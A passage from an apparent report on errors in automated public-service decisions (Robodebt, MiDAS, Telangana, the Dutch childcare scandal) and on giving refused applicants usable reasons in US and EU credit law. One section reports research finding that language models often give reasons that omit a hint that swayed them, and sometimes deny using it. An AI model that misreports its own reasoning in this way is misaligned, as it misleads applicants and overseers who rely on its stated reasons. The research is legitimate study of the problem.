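Carney adds that a jobseeker whom the tool wrongly rates as high risk benefits if the rating gives access to voluntary training, but is harmed if it brings compulsory programmes and penalties.

### How Robodebt worked

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, commonly called Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments it believed people should not have received. It is the best documented case of automated error in a public service, because it led to a royal commission, a corruption inquiry and two long judgments.

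Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings fortnightly. The tax office holds totals for much longer periods. For years the welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the two sets of figures and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A staff member reviewed the case and could ask the employer for payroll records. Staff completed about 20,000 of these investigations a year.

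Robodebt removed the employee from the process, which Murphy (2021) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved the first settlement. The system took the tax office's record of a person's pay, spread the total evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income. If the person did not reply or couldn't produce enough evidence, the system treated the average as their actual earnings, calculated a debt and sent a demand. The government could then take the money from their tax refund or bank account. By the end of 2016 the system was starting about 20,000 of these cases a week.

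For example, Dan earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse from July to December, then loses the job and lives on benefit from January to June with no earnings. He correctly reports zero income every fortnight he is on benefit. His tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 fortnights and wrongly credits him with A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when he had none.

Benefits fall as income rises, at a rate called the taper. Use a simplified one, in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 a fortnight:

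false debt = 13 fortnights × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

The real taper was steeper at this income, so the real demand would have been somewhat larger. The error does not cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates Dan's pay from July to December, but he drew no benefit in those months, so this does not reduce the demand.

Another recipient, Kim, earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of that year, also drew benefit from January to June, and reported no income. Kim really does owe A$5,850. Dan and Kim have identical tax totals and benefit records, so no calculation on those records can show which of them was honest, and only payslips or bank statements can settle it.

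Dan would have been safe if his employer had recorded the dates of the job and the system had spread his pay over only those months. But an employer could enter the whole financial year, and casual workers' pay varies within any set of dates. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the royal commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that students were also badly placed because the academic and tax years don't coincide. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney 2026) reports, from the department's own data, that fewer than one in ten of its clients had stable earnings. Averaging was therefore a guess for all but that small group.

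### Silence counted as agreement

The new system required people to show that they didn't owe money, whereas before the government had to show that they did. Sometimes they needed payslips from a job they had left five or six years earlier, at a firm that might no longer exist.

Many people could not get as far as objecting to the debt. *Robodebt*, an essay by Moynihan, a scholar of administrative burden, describes the letters and website in detail. The department wrote to the address in its database, which could be years old. The letter gave no phone number, and did not explain which period the overpayment covered or that the person could ask for more time. Online, people had to scroll through a long legal text and click "Next". Small print at the bottom explained that clicking meant accepting the debt and a repayment plan. People who skimmed, as most people do online, lost their chance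 to object.

Moynihan's central point is that the department treated people who didn't answer as having agreed, and so as proof that the system was right. In early 2017 the department acknowledged that about one in five of those who got a first letter turned out to owe nothing, and ministers presented this as the process working as intended. The figure could not include anyone who had moved house, given up or clicked "Next", because the department had already counted them among the four in five who owed. Recalculating a few hundred randomly chosen debts from payslips would have given a much better estimate.

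Every debt that rested on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, but some of the people charged did owe money. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose debts, once the government recalculated them with other evidence, were at least as large as the amount it had collected. The share of debts that were wrong in amount remains uncertain.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

In late 2014, before Robodebt existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised the department that averaging income might not fit the law, because the law required actual fortnightly income. Separate policy advice noted that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong. In February 2015 officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet no longer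 mentioned averaging and falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach 2026), the judgment on the second settlement, includes the royal commission's account of these events. The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

According to Moynihan, Centrelink staff reported in early 2016 that the system was raising debts without proof, and managers dismissed their reports. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents charities, asked the government to suspend the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal bodies, then opened an inquiry and concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law.

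The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry. It also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission called both cases serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

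People who appealed often won. Murphy records that by the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not change the system or take the rulings to a court, which would have settled the question for everybody. It paid or cancelled the individual debts and kept using the system. Carney (2023) estimates that the tribunal corrected 0.05 per cent of robodebts. With so few corrections, the system would have seemed to work well to anyone who judged it by its appeals.

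A test case, *Amato v The Commonwealth*, led the government to end the practice. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the process broke the law. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and a few days later, on 27 November, it consented to a court declaration that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In May 2020 it promised refunds.

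According to the courts, the government unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. Carney, using the royal commission's report, counts 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. On either count, the government wrongly claimed about as much money as it had hoped to save.

### What the victims got

In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of the refunds. He called the affair a "shameful chapter" but thought the evidence pointed to a blunder, because little of it suggested that ministers and officials knew the system was unlawful.

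The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Its report of July 2023, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that departments should explain in plain language where they automate decisions, publish the rules and algorithms so that outside experts can check them, and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also proposed a body that could audit automated decisions, including for fairness.

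Two claimants used the new documents to challenge the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation. It did not admit liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the 2021 settlement and approved the new one, calling Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration".

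If the government took money from someone for a purely averaged debt, that person can claim a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence. People who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness or other injury. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if the debt contributed to the death. Judges in both cases had evidence of suicides.

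Victims had to register to be paid, and about 125,000 did, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The class had some 648,000 members when the first settlement went to court, though many were not eligible for money. Any money left in the fund at the end goes back to the government. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, up to thirteen years after the first demands.

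Australia has since found errors in another automated welfare system. The Targeted Compliance Framework suspends jobseekers' payments when they miss appointments or other obligations. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the government was running it contrary to law. One fault was that the system started a deadline too early. Jobseekers had 28 days from the day the agency notified them to get back in touch with an employment adviser before it cancelled their payments, but the system counted from the day they missed the contact. Carney's 2026 lecture gives an estimate of about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments because of this. An auditor who checked a few dozen cases by hand against the legislation would probably have caught the error.

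### Michigan and Telangana

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). When an employer's quarterly wage report did not match a claimant's weekly reports, MiDAS could spread the quarter's pay evenly over its weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made over longer periods. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking when the benefits ended. If the person did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the disputed amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

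The agency later re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone between 2013 and 2015, and reversed 93 per cent of them. Because the agency reviewed all these cases, including those of people who had never appealed, the figure comes close to a true error rate. However, it covers only findings of fraud, and some of the people cleared had been overpaid through an honest mistake. The agency also re-examined about 31,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and reversed 44 per cent. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but still very high, probably because they were working from the same mismatched data.

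The litigation lasted more than eight years. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages when it took their property without a fair hearing. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in early 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, a fraction of those accused through MiDAS.

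The third case concerns food rations in a much poorer place, the Indian state of Telangana. Officials there used a system called Samagra Vedika, which links records about the same person across government databases, to find households too well off for subsidised rations. Linking records is difficult where many people share a name and addresses are informal. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi described one family's case in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera. Bismillah Bee's household lost its ration card because the system had matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car that belonged to a man named Syed Hyder Ali.

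Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards, mostly without checking in person first. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to verify the cancellations in the field. By July that year they had processed 205,734 requests and found 15,471 of the households eligible, or 7.5 per cent. If the share held for every cancelled card, more than 140,000 households lost subsidised food by mistake. The true share could be lower, because people who asked for a check may have been more likely than others to be eligible. It could also be higher, because some of the hungriest may never have heard that they could ask, and officials may have refused some eligible people a second time.

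Telangana's error rate of 7.5 per cent was far lower than Michigan's 93 per cent, but many of the households there had no savings to live on while they disputed the decision, and getting the card back could take months or years.

### "It was not AI"

Defenders of newer systems object that cases like these are poor evidence about AI, and on Robodebt they have a good argument. The royal commission, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described a set of fixed business rules that was "extremely rigid". Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, distinguishes automated decisions, in which a computer in effect replaces the official, from AI, which produces predictions or recommendations without explicit programming. By those definitions, Robodebt was automation, not AI. The sociologist Paul Henman made a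 related point in the title of a 2025 article, which includes the phrase "why Robodebt was not a techno-failure". Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compared Robodebt to giving a job to an underqualified employee and blamed the people who misjudged what the machine could do.

Automation didn't cause the mistake, but it explains most of its scale. A clerk with a calculator could have averaged Dan's income, staff had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, and the policy was unlawful before anyone wrote the software. But at 20,000 investigations a year, the old staff would have needed more than twenty years to reach the 433,000 people whom the system reached in four. Staff would also have met, or at least spoken to, some of those people, and the first few hundred cases like Dan's might have been enough to stop the practice.

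Some of the systems that went wrong did more than apply simple rules. Samagra Vedika estimates whether two records belong to the same person, which is closer to what AI does. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to screen applications for advance payments of its main benefit, Universal Credit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the department's internal assessment had found that the model selected people for investigation unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In its defence, the department said that an official always makes the final decision.

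Some lessons from Robodebt and MiDAS apply to any model, however capable, and the most important is about missing information. A current language model that received only Dan's tax total and benefit record could not work out which fortnights he worked. Unlike Robodebt, it might well notice that the records don't settle the matter, and it could ask for payslips and read them. But if the office still treats a missing reply as agreement, it will raise the same debts, even if the model's letters are more convincing.

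Officials at Human Services had a target for savings but no target for avoiding wrongful debts. A capable model makes it cheaper to pursue people, and an agency with a similar savings target will probably use it to pursue more of them.

Michigan's 93 per cent error rate comes from one badly designed system and one set of data, so it can't be applied to AI in general. A modern system might do far better or, on unusual cases, worse. The only useful error rate for a new service comes from redoing a sample of its own decisions, and doing so again each time the provider changes the model. AI may make these audits cheaper by collecting the documents for the caseworker, but a model that also judges the audited cases could repeat the mistakes the audit is meant to find.

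In one respect, a learned model's errors are harder to correct than Robodebt's were. Robodebt used an averaging formula, so anyone who saw it could prove in a few lines that it was wrong, and the government could search its records for every debt that used it. A model that weighs documents may refuse one applicant and approve another in nearly identical circumstances. The sample of 1,000 refusals in the allowance office showed that about 3,000 of the year's 20,000 were wrong, but it identified only 150 of the people affected. To find the others, caseworkers would have to redo the remaining 19,000 refusals. At an hour per refusal, that would take a team of twelve about a year.

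## Whether a refused person can learn the reason

People who are wrongly refused a service can often find the mistake themselves, without waiting for an audit, if the provider tells them which fact it relied on. Lending best shows how well this works, because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s and learn how to derive those reasons from formulas.

### How a credit score produces reasons

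A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. To build a simple one, a lender takes several years of past loans, compares borrowers who repaid with those who didn't on characteristics such as how much of their card limits they were using, and turns each difference into points. On a common scale, every 20 points double the odds of repayment. If people who use most of their limits have one-eighth the odds of repaying that people who use little have, after allowing for other differences between them, high card use lowers the score by 60 points, because eight is three doublings.

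Suppose a lender's pass mark is 620 and an applicant with nothing against her would score 700. Marta, an imaginary applicant, loses 60 points for high card use, 40 for a short credit history and 30 for several recent applications:

700 − 60 − 40 − 30 = 570

A borrower who scores 570 misses a cutoff of 620 by 50 points. Refusing her isn't arbitrary, because if 40 borrowers repay for every one who defaults at 620, only about seven repay for every one who defaults at 570.

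To produce the reasons, the lender's software sorts the losses by size and gives each a reason code, a number that stands for a stock sentence such as "too many recent applications". Marta's notice would list the three reasons in the order below, without the two columns on the right.

| Reason | Points lost | Score if she fixed only this | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card use | 60 | 630 | Approved |
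| Short credit history | 40 | 610 | Refused |
| Recent applications | 30 | 600 | Refused |

Marta could reach 640 just by cutting her card use. Fixing the other two problems would also get her there, but those will only improve with time. From the notice, she can guess that card use matters most, but she can't tell that cutting it would be enough or how far she has to cut it.

Vague advice can lead a refused person to lower her own credit score. Suppose she has two cards with limits of $5,000 each and owes $4,000 on one and $1,000 on the other, so she is using 50 per cent of her total limit. If she pays off the smaller debt and closes that card to be safe, she owes $4,000 against a limit of $5,000, which is 80 per cent, and her score may fall even though she owes less.

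The list of reasons also depends on whom the lender compares Marta with. The table compares her with someone who loses no points. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule against discrimination in lending, describes two other comparisons, with the average applicant and with the average person who only just passed. Suppose people who just pass lose 25 points for card use, 45 for a short history and 10 for recent applications, which gives them a score of 620. Marta loses 35 more points than they do for card use, 20 more for recent applications and 5 fewer for a short history. These differences add up to the 50 points she missed by. Because she loses fewer points than they do for a short history, it is no longer a reason for the refusal, although it came second in the table.

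### When two facts matter only together

Marta's score is easy to explain because it is a sum of points. Many newer models instead learn how facts interact, so a fact that is harmless alone may count heavily when combined with another.

Suppose a model refuses people only if they started a new job in the past six months and are also using most of their card limits. The model refuses Marta, who meets both conditions, so neither one alone explains the refusal.

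One way to find out is to change one fact at a time. The model would have approved Marta if she had kept her old job, so the new job looks wholly responsible. The same is true of her card use. Another way is to start from an applicant with neither fact and add them one by one. Adding the new job first changes nothing, and adding the card use then triggers the refusal, so card use seems to be the whole reason. In the opposite order, the job does.

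Shapley values, an idea from game theory that many lenders and vendors use to explain models, deal with this by averaging over every order. Starting from an applicant with neither fact, each of Marta's facts gets half the blame. In practice, though, the software usually starts from a sample of real applicants, and then the answer depends on the sample. Suppose that 10 per cent of the lender's applicants have a new job, 80 per cent have high card use, and the two facts are unrelated, so the model refuses 8 per cent of them. Adding the new job first raises the chance of refusal from 8 to 80 per cent, and adding the card use raises it to 100. In the other order, card use raises it from 8 to 10 per cent and the new job from 10 to 100. The averages are:

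new job = (72 + 90) ÷ 2 = 81 points
card use = (20 + 2) ÷ 2 = 11 points

So the notice would give the new job as the main reason. At a lender where new jobs were common and high card use was rare, the same model would refuse Marta for the same two facts, but the notice would give her card use as the main reason.

These methods are all valid, but they answer slightly different questions, and Marta cares only about what she could do to get the loan. If the notice gives her new job as the reason, she may wait six months when paying down a card would have been enough. A better notice would tell her that the lender refuses applicants with her combination of job history and card balance, and that changing either would get her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) recommends counterfactual explanations like this one. A lender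 can produce them for any model it can run again with different inputs. However, dozens of changes might work, and someone has to choose the ones that are realistic for the applicant.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagree in practice, and that the data scientists who used them had no principled way to choose between them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should avoid this problem by using models simple enough for people to read. In her experience, such models are often about as accurate on data such as credit records.

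### When a language model gives the reason

A lender could also give the whole file to a language model and ask it for a decision and a letter. The letter will be fluent and will probably mention facts from the file, but those facts may not have produced the decision. Researchers have tested whether they do.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint to an answer added to the prompt. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models gave different reasons for the answer.

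Another Anthropic paper that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found mismatches without planting any hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, and the models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in well under 1 per cent of pairs for the best models they tested, but in 13 per cent for a weaker one.

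The evaluation group METR reported a more hopeful result in August 2025. It repeated the hint experiment with hints so hard to use that a model had to work through them step by step, and found that the written reasoning then almost always showed the model using the hint. Written reasoning therefore seems more reliable on problems that a model cannot solve without writing out the steps. A short loan application may not be such a problem, because a model can probably decide whether to approve it before writing anything.

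Asking the model directly does not reliably reveal the reason either. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden reported that models denied relying on hints even when he asked them about unusual content in the prompt and allowed them to use it.

These experiments used quiz questions and since-replaced models, so their percentages don't apply to a lender's system today. But a lender can test its own letters the same way. If a letter gives high card use as the reason, the lender can lower the card use in a copy of the file, change nothing else, and run the case again, several times if the answers vary. If the refusals continue, either the reason was false or the letter left out another one. A lender can also avoid this problem by using the language model only to read payslips and bank statements, then calculating a points score from the figures, so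 that the reasons come from arithmetic.

### What American lenders must tell people

A US lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days, that gives the main reasons or explains how to ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also requires lenders to disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

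The notice also helps people to dispute the facts. If a report from a credit bureau or a similar company contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant then has 60 days to ask that company for a free copy of the report, according to the consumer guide Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026), and can dispute any errors in it. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission found that about one consumer in five had an error on at least one of their three main credit reports, and about one in twenty had errors that could have led to worse loan terms. But these rights depend on how the lender got the information, and PYMNTS gives rent history as an example. Lenders now use more of this kind of data, and an applicant is unlikely to know how the lender got it.

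As models became more complicated, some lenders wondered whether they still had to explain them. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that the duty was the same whatever technology a lender used, and that a lender was breaking the law if it could not give specific reasons because its model was too complex. In its next circular on the subject (CFPB, 2023), the bureau said that lenders could not tick the nearest box on its sample forms' checklist of reasons if that box did not accurately describe what had happened. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to describe the behaviour it objected to.

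The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau said the withdrawal was not necessarily final but told its staff not to enforce or rely on the documents. The circulars had only interpreted the law, so the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, a legal charity, explained in May 2025 how lawyers can still use the withdrawn texts in court (NCLC, 2025). A refused applicant still has the same right but now has less help from the regulator in enforcing it.

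The bureau amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, effective in July, to the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants, and special lending programmes. None alters the notices. A separate rule on small-business lending removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report to the bureau, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*. Each refused business will still get its own reasons, but researchers won't be able to see whether a lender gives nearly everybody the same reason, which would suggest that its notices are meaningless.

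In November 2026 Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the guidance does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation whenever a lender uses AI to refuse credit, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the audits would probably add more than the guarantee.

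Colorado is going further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they can help people who are struggling to repay a loan they already have (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Irena would have found her son's wage in a list of this data. Marta would have found her card balances, but she would not have learned which of the listed facts had counted against her. Some models use hundreds of facts, so people need the reason as well as the data.

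### What Europeans can ask for

European rights to an explanation come mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, and lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

EU rules on automated decisions seemed not to cover credit bureaus. A German who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general outline and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not explain a number it had not calculated. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

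The Court then had to decide what a credit bureau must explain. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* recounts how an Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, but the dispute over what she should get continued. In CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data, clear enough for her to understand and challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm is neither required nor enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.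 For example, Marta's notice could say that lower card use would have brought her to 630.

Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy under an Austrian provision that generally rules out access where it would endanger a business secret (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The Court did not accept such a blanket exclusion. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a company that wants to withhold information must show it to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

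Even after the ruling, the customer has to take the explanation largely on trust, because she can't see the model. The Vienna court had asked about this, and *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, discusses how someone could verify that an explanation is accurate and consistent with the rating. An authority that can examine the model in private could check this for her. But the Vienna court waited from 2022 to 2025 for answers to its questions, a long delay for someone who needs a phone contract.

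Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects them. If they ask, the organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so a bank can't avoid the duty by having an employee sign off the refusal. The systems covered include those that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, and health and life insurance. But the credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud, so people whose bank accounts are frozen by a fraud filter may not have this right. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

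It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed parts. The website *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes in the amending law, none of which concerns Article 86. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027, a date that the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives. A lender could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can demand an explanation of one. A customer could answer that Article 86 refers to the systems on the Act's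 list, which already exists. The wording of the dates favours the customer, but until a court decides, an assessor should not count on Article 86 for a refusal made before December 2027.

Borrowers have a more definite right under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess them, they can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment, and a review.

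### The case for saying less

Lenders worry that people who know how a score works will game it, and some do. In the 2000s, American companies sold places as an "authorised user" on a stranger's well-kept credit card, and the buyer's score rose because the card's history appeared on their report. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, announced in 2007 that it would stop counting authorised-user accounts, then decided to keep counting them but try to filter out the purchased ones.

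Whether a lender loses by giving the reason depends on what the person does with it. If Marta pays down her cards, her score rises and she becomes a safer borrower, so the lender loses nothing by telling her. But paying to be added to a stranger's card raises a person's score without making them a safer borrower. A sensible response is to drop or repair characteristics that people can easily fake, which also improves the model. FICO has long published the general weight of each group of characteristics, such as 35 per cent for payment history and 30 per cent for amounts owed, and lenders still find the score useful.

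The objection to giving reasons is much stronger for fraud checks, because a thief who learns which pattern of transfers set off the alarm will avoid that pattern next time. Laws against money laundering can also forbid a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them. But an honest customer still needs something to dispute, and the bank can often ask about a particular payment without revealing the rule that flagged it. Where it can't, someone independent who can see the whole file should check the decision.

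Vendors also argue that explanations give away products that cost them a great deal to develop. But a single notice reveals little. Marta would learn that lowering her card use is worth 60 points to her, but not the points for anyone else or the data behind them. Someone who collected thousands of notices would learn more. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that certain detailed explanations let an outsider rebuild a model with far fewer queries than if they saw only its answers. So a company has a better case for denying explanations to a competitor who submits thousands of made-up applications than for denying one to a real applicant.

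Vendors have a better argument, which is that complex models approve more people. In 2019 the CFPB published results supplied by Upstart, an American online lender, in which its model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Upstart had an interest in the result, but if even half of the gain is real, requiring simple models would mean that some people were refused loans. Most of them would prefer an unexplained approval to a well-explained refusal. That is a reason to allow complex models, but it doesn't excuse a lender from explaining its refusals. Even if the lender can't describe everything the model does, it can test which changes to an application would have led to approval and list them in the refusal letter.

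### A test for refusal notices

An assessor can test whether a service's reasons are usable by giving 50 randomly chosen recent refusal notices, with the names removed, to people who have used a similar service but never worked for one. If many applicants read in a second language, some of these readers should too. For each notice, the readers write down which fact the provider relied on, where it came from, what they would dispute if it were wrong, and what they would change if it were right.

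The assessor then opens the file. A notice passes if the reader identified the fact that led to the refusal, and if rerunning a copy of the case with the correction or change made turns the refusal into an approval. If nothing the person could do would help, as with an age limit, the notice should make that clear so that they can stop trying. Three versions of Marta's notice show the difference.

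| Notice | Can she dispute it? | Can she change it? |
|---|---|---|
| You do not meet our lending criteria. | No | No |
| Your card balances are too high for your limits. | Only if she guesses where the figure came from | She knows what to reduce, but not by how much |
| The credit bureau we used reports that you are using 90 per cent of your card limits. Below 30 per cent, we would have approved you. | Yes, with the bureau, once the notice names it | Yes |

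If the third notice's promise depended on the rest of her file staying the same, it would need one more check, because another late payment could cancel the gain. The notice should therefore include the date of the data.

If all 50 notices pass, the true failure rate is probably below 6 per cent. If ten fail, the rate is probably between 11 and 33 per cent, and the assessor should look at what the ten have in common. Irena's message, "household income exceeds the limit", would fail.

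## Whether a person can depart from the rule

A usable reason alone would not have got Irena her allowance, because the rules required a certificate she didn't have yet. She needed someone with the discretion to accept her son's foreign lease for now. An assessor should find out whether anybody in the service can do that, and how often they do.

### How discretion disappears

Designers can build a rule into software so that nobody can depart from it. If the allowance office's system has a box for the certificate and none for other evidence, clerks cannot enter Irena's lease even if they believe her. The designers may have left out leases by oversight, without meaning to refuse them.

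In other services, staff deal with the person but can't change the result. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool works out how much care funding older people get, and the assessors who use it must accept its result, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a University of Technology Sydney submission to the Australian Senate (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). By March 2026, people had asked for 834 reviews of its results, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the tool.

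A provider can also give reviewers full power to change results but so little time that they approve nearly everything. Outsiders will find this hard to notice because a qualified person still signs each refusal.

The remedies differ because staff who can't edit the result need a way to change it, while a doctor who has one second per case needs more time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

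The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs, and more than 90 per cent for those on low incomes. The tax office pays in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. Parents pay the rest and must be able to prove that they did.

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that organised criminals had fraudulently claimed benefits and sent the money to Bulgaria. Blokker (2026) recounts in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* that the outcry helped to produce a much harsher policy on childcare benefits. The tax office used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to audit. Its indicators included the distance from home to the nursery and whether the parents had a foreign background. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax office €2.75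 million.

Officials checked the applications that scored highest, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they got no information about why an application had scored high. An official who doesn't know the reason for suspicion can't dismiss a bad one, and may keep looking until they find some fault.

A small fault was enough to ruin a family. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €14,000 a year, of which the state pays 90 per cent, or €12,600. She should pay €1,400 herself but can prove only €1,300. A proportionate correction would recalculate the benefit on the €13,900 she can account for:

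0.9 × €13,900 = €12,510, so she repays €90

The tax office instead reclaimed the whole year's benefit of €12,600, which is 140 times as much. Poorer parents received the largest benefits, so they got the largest repayment demands.

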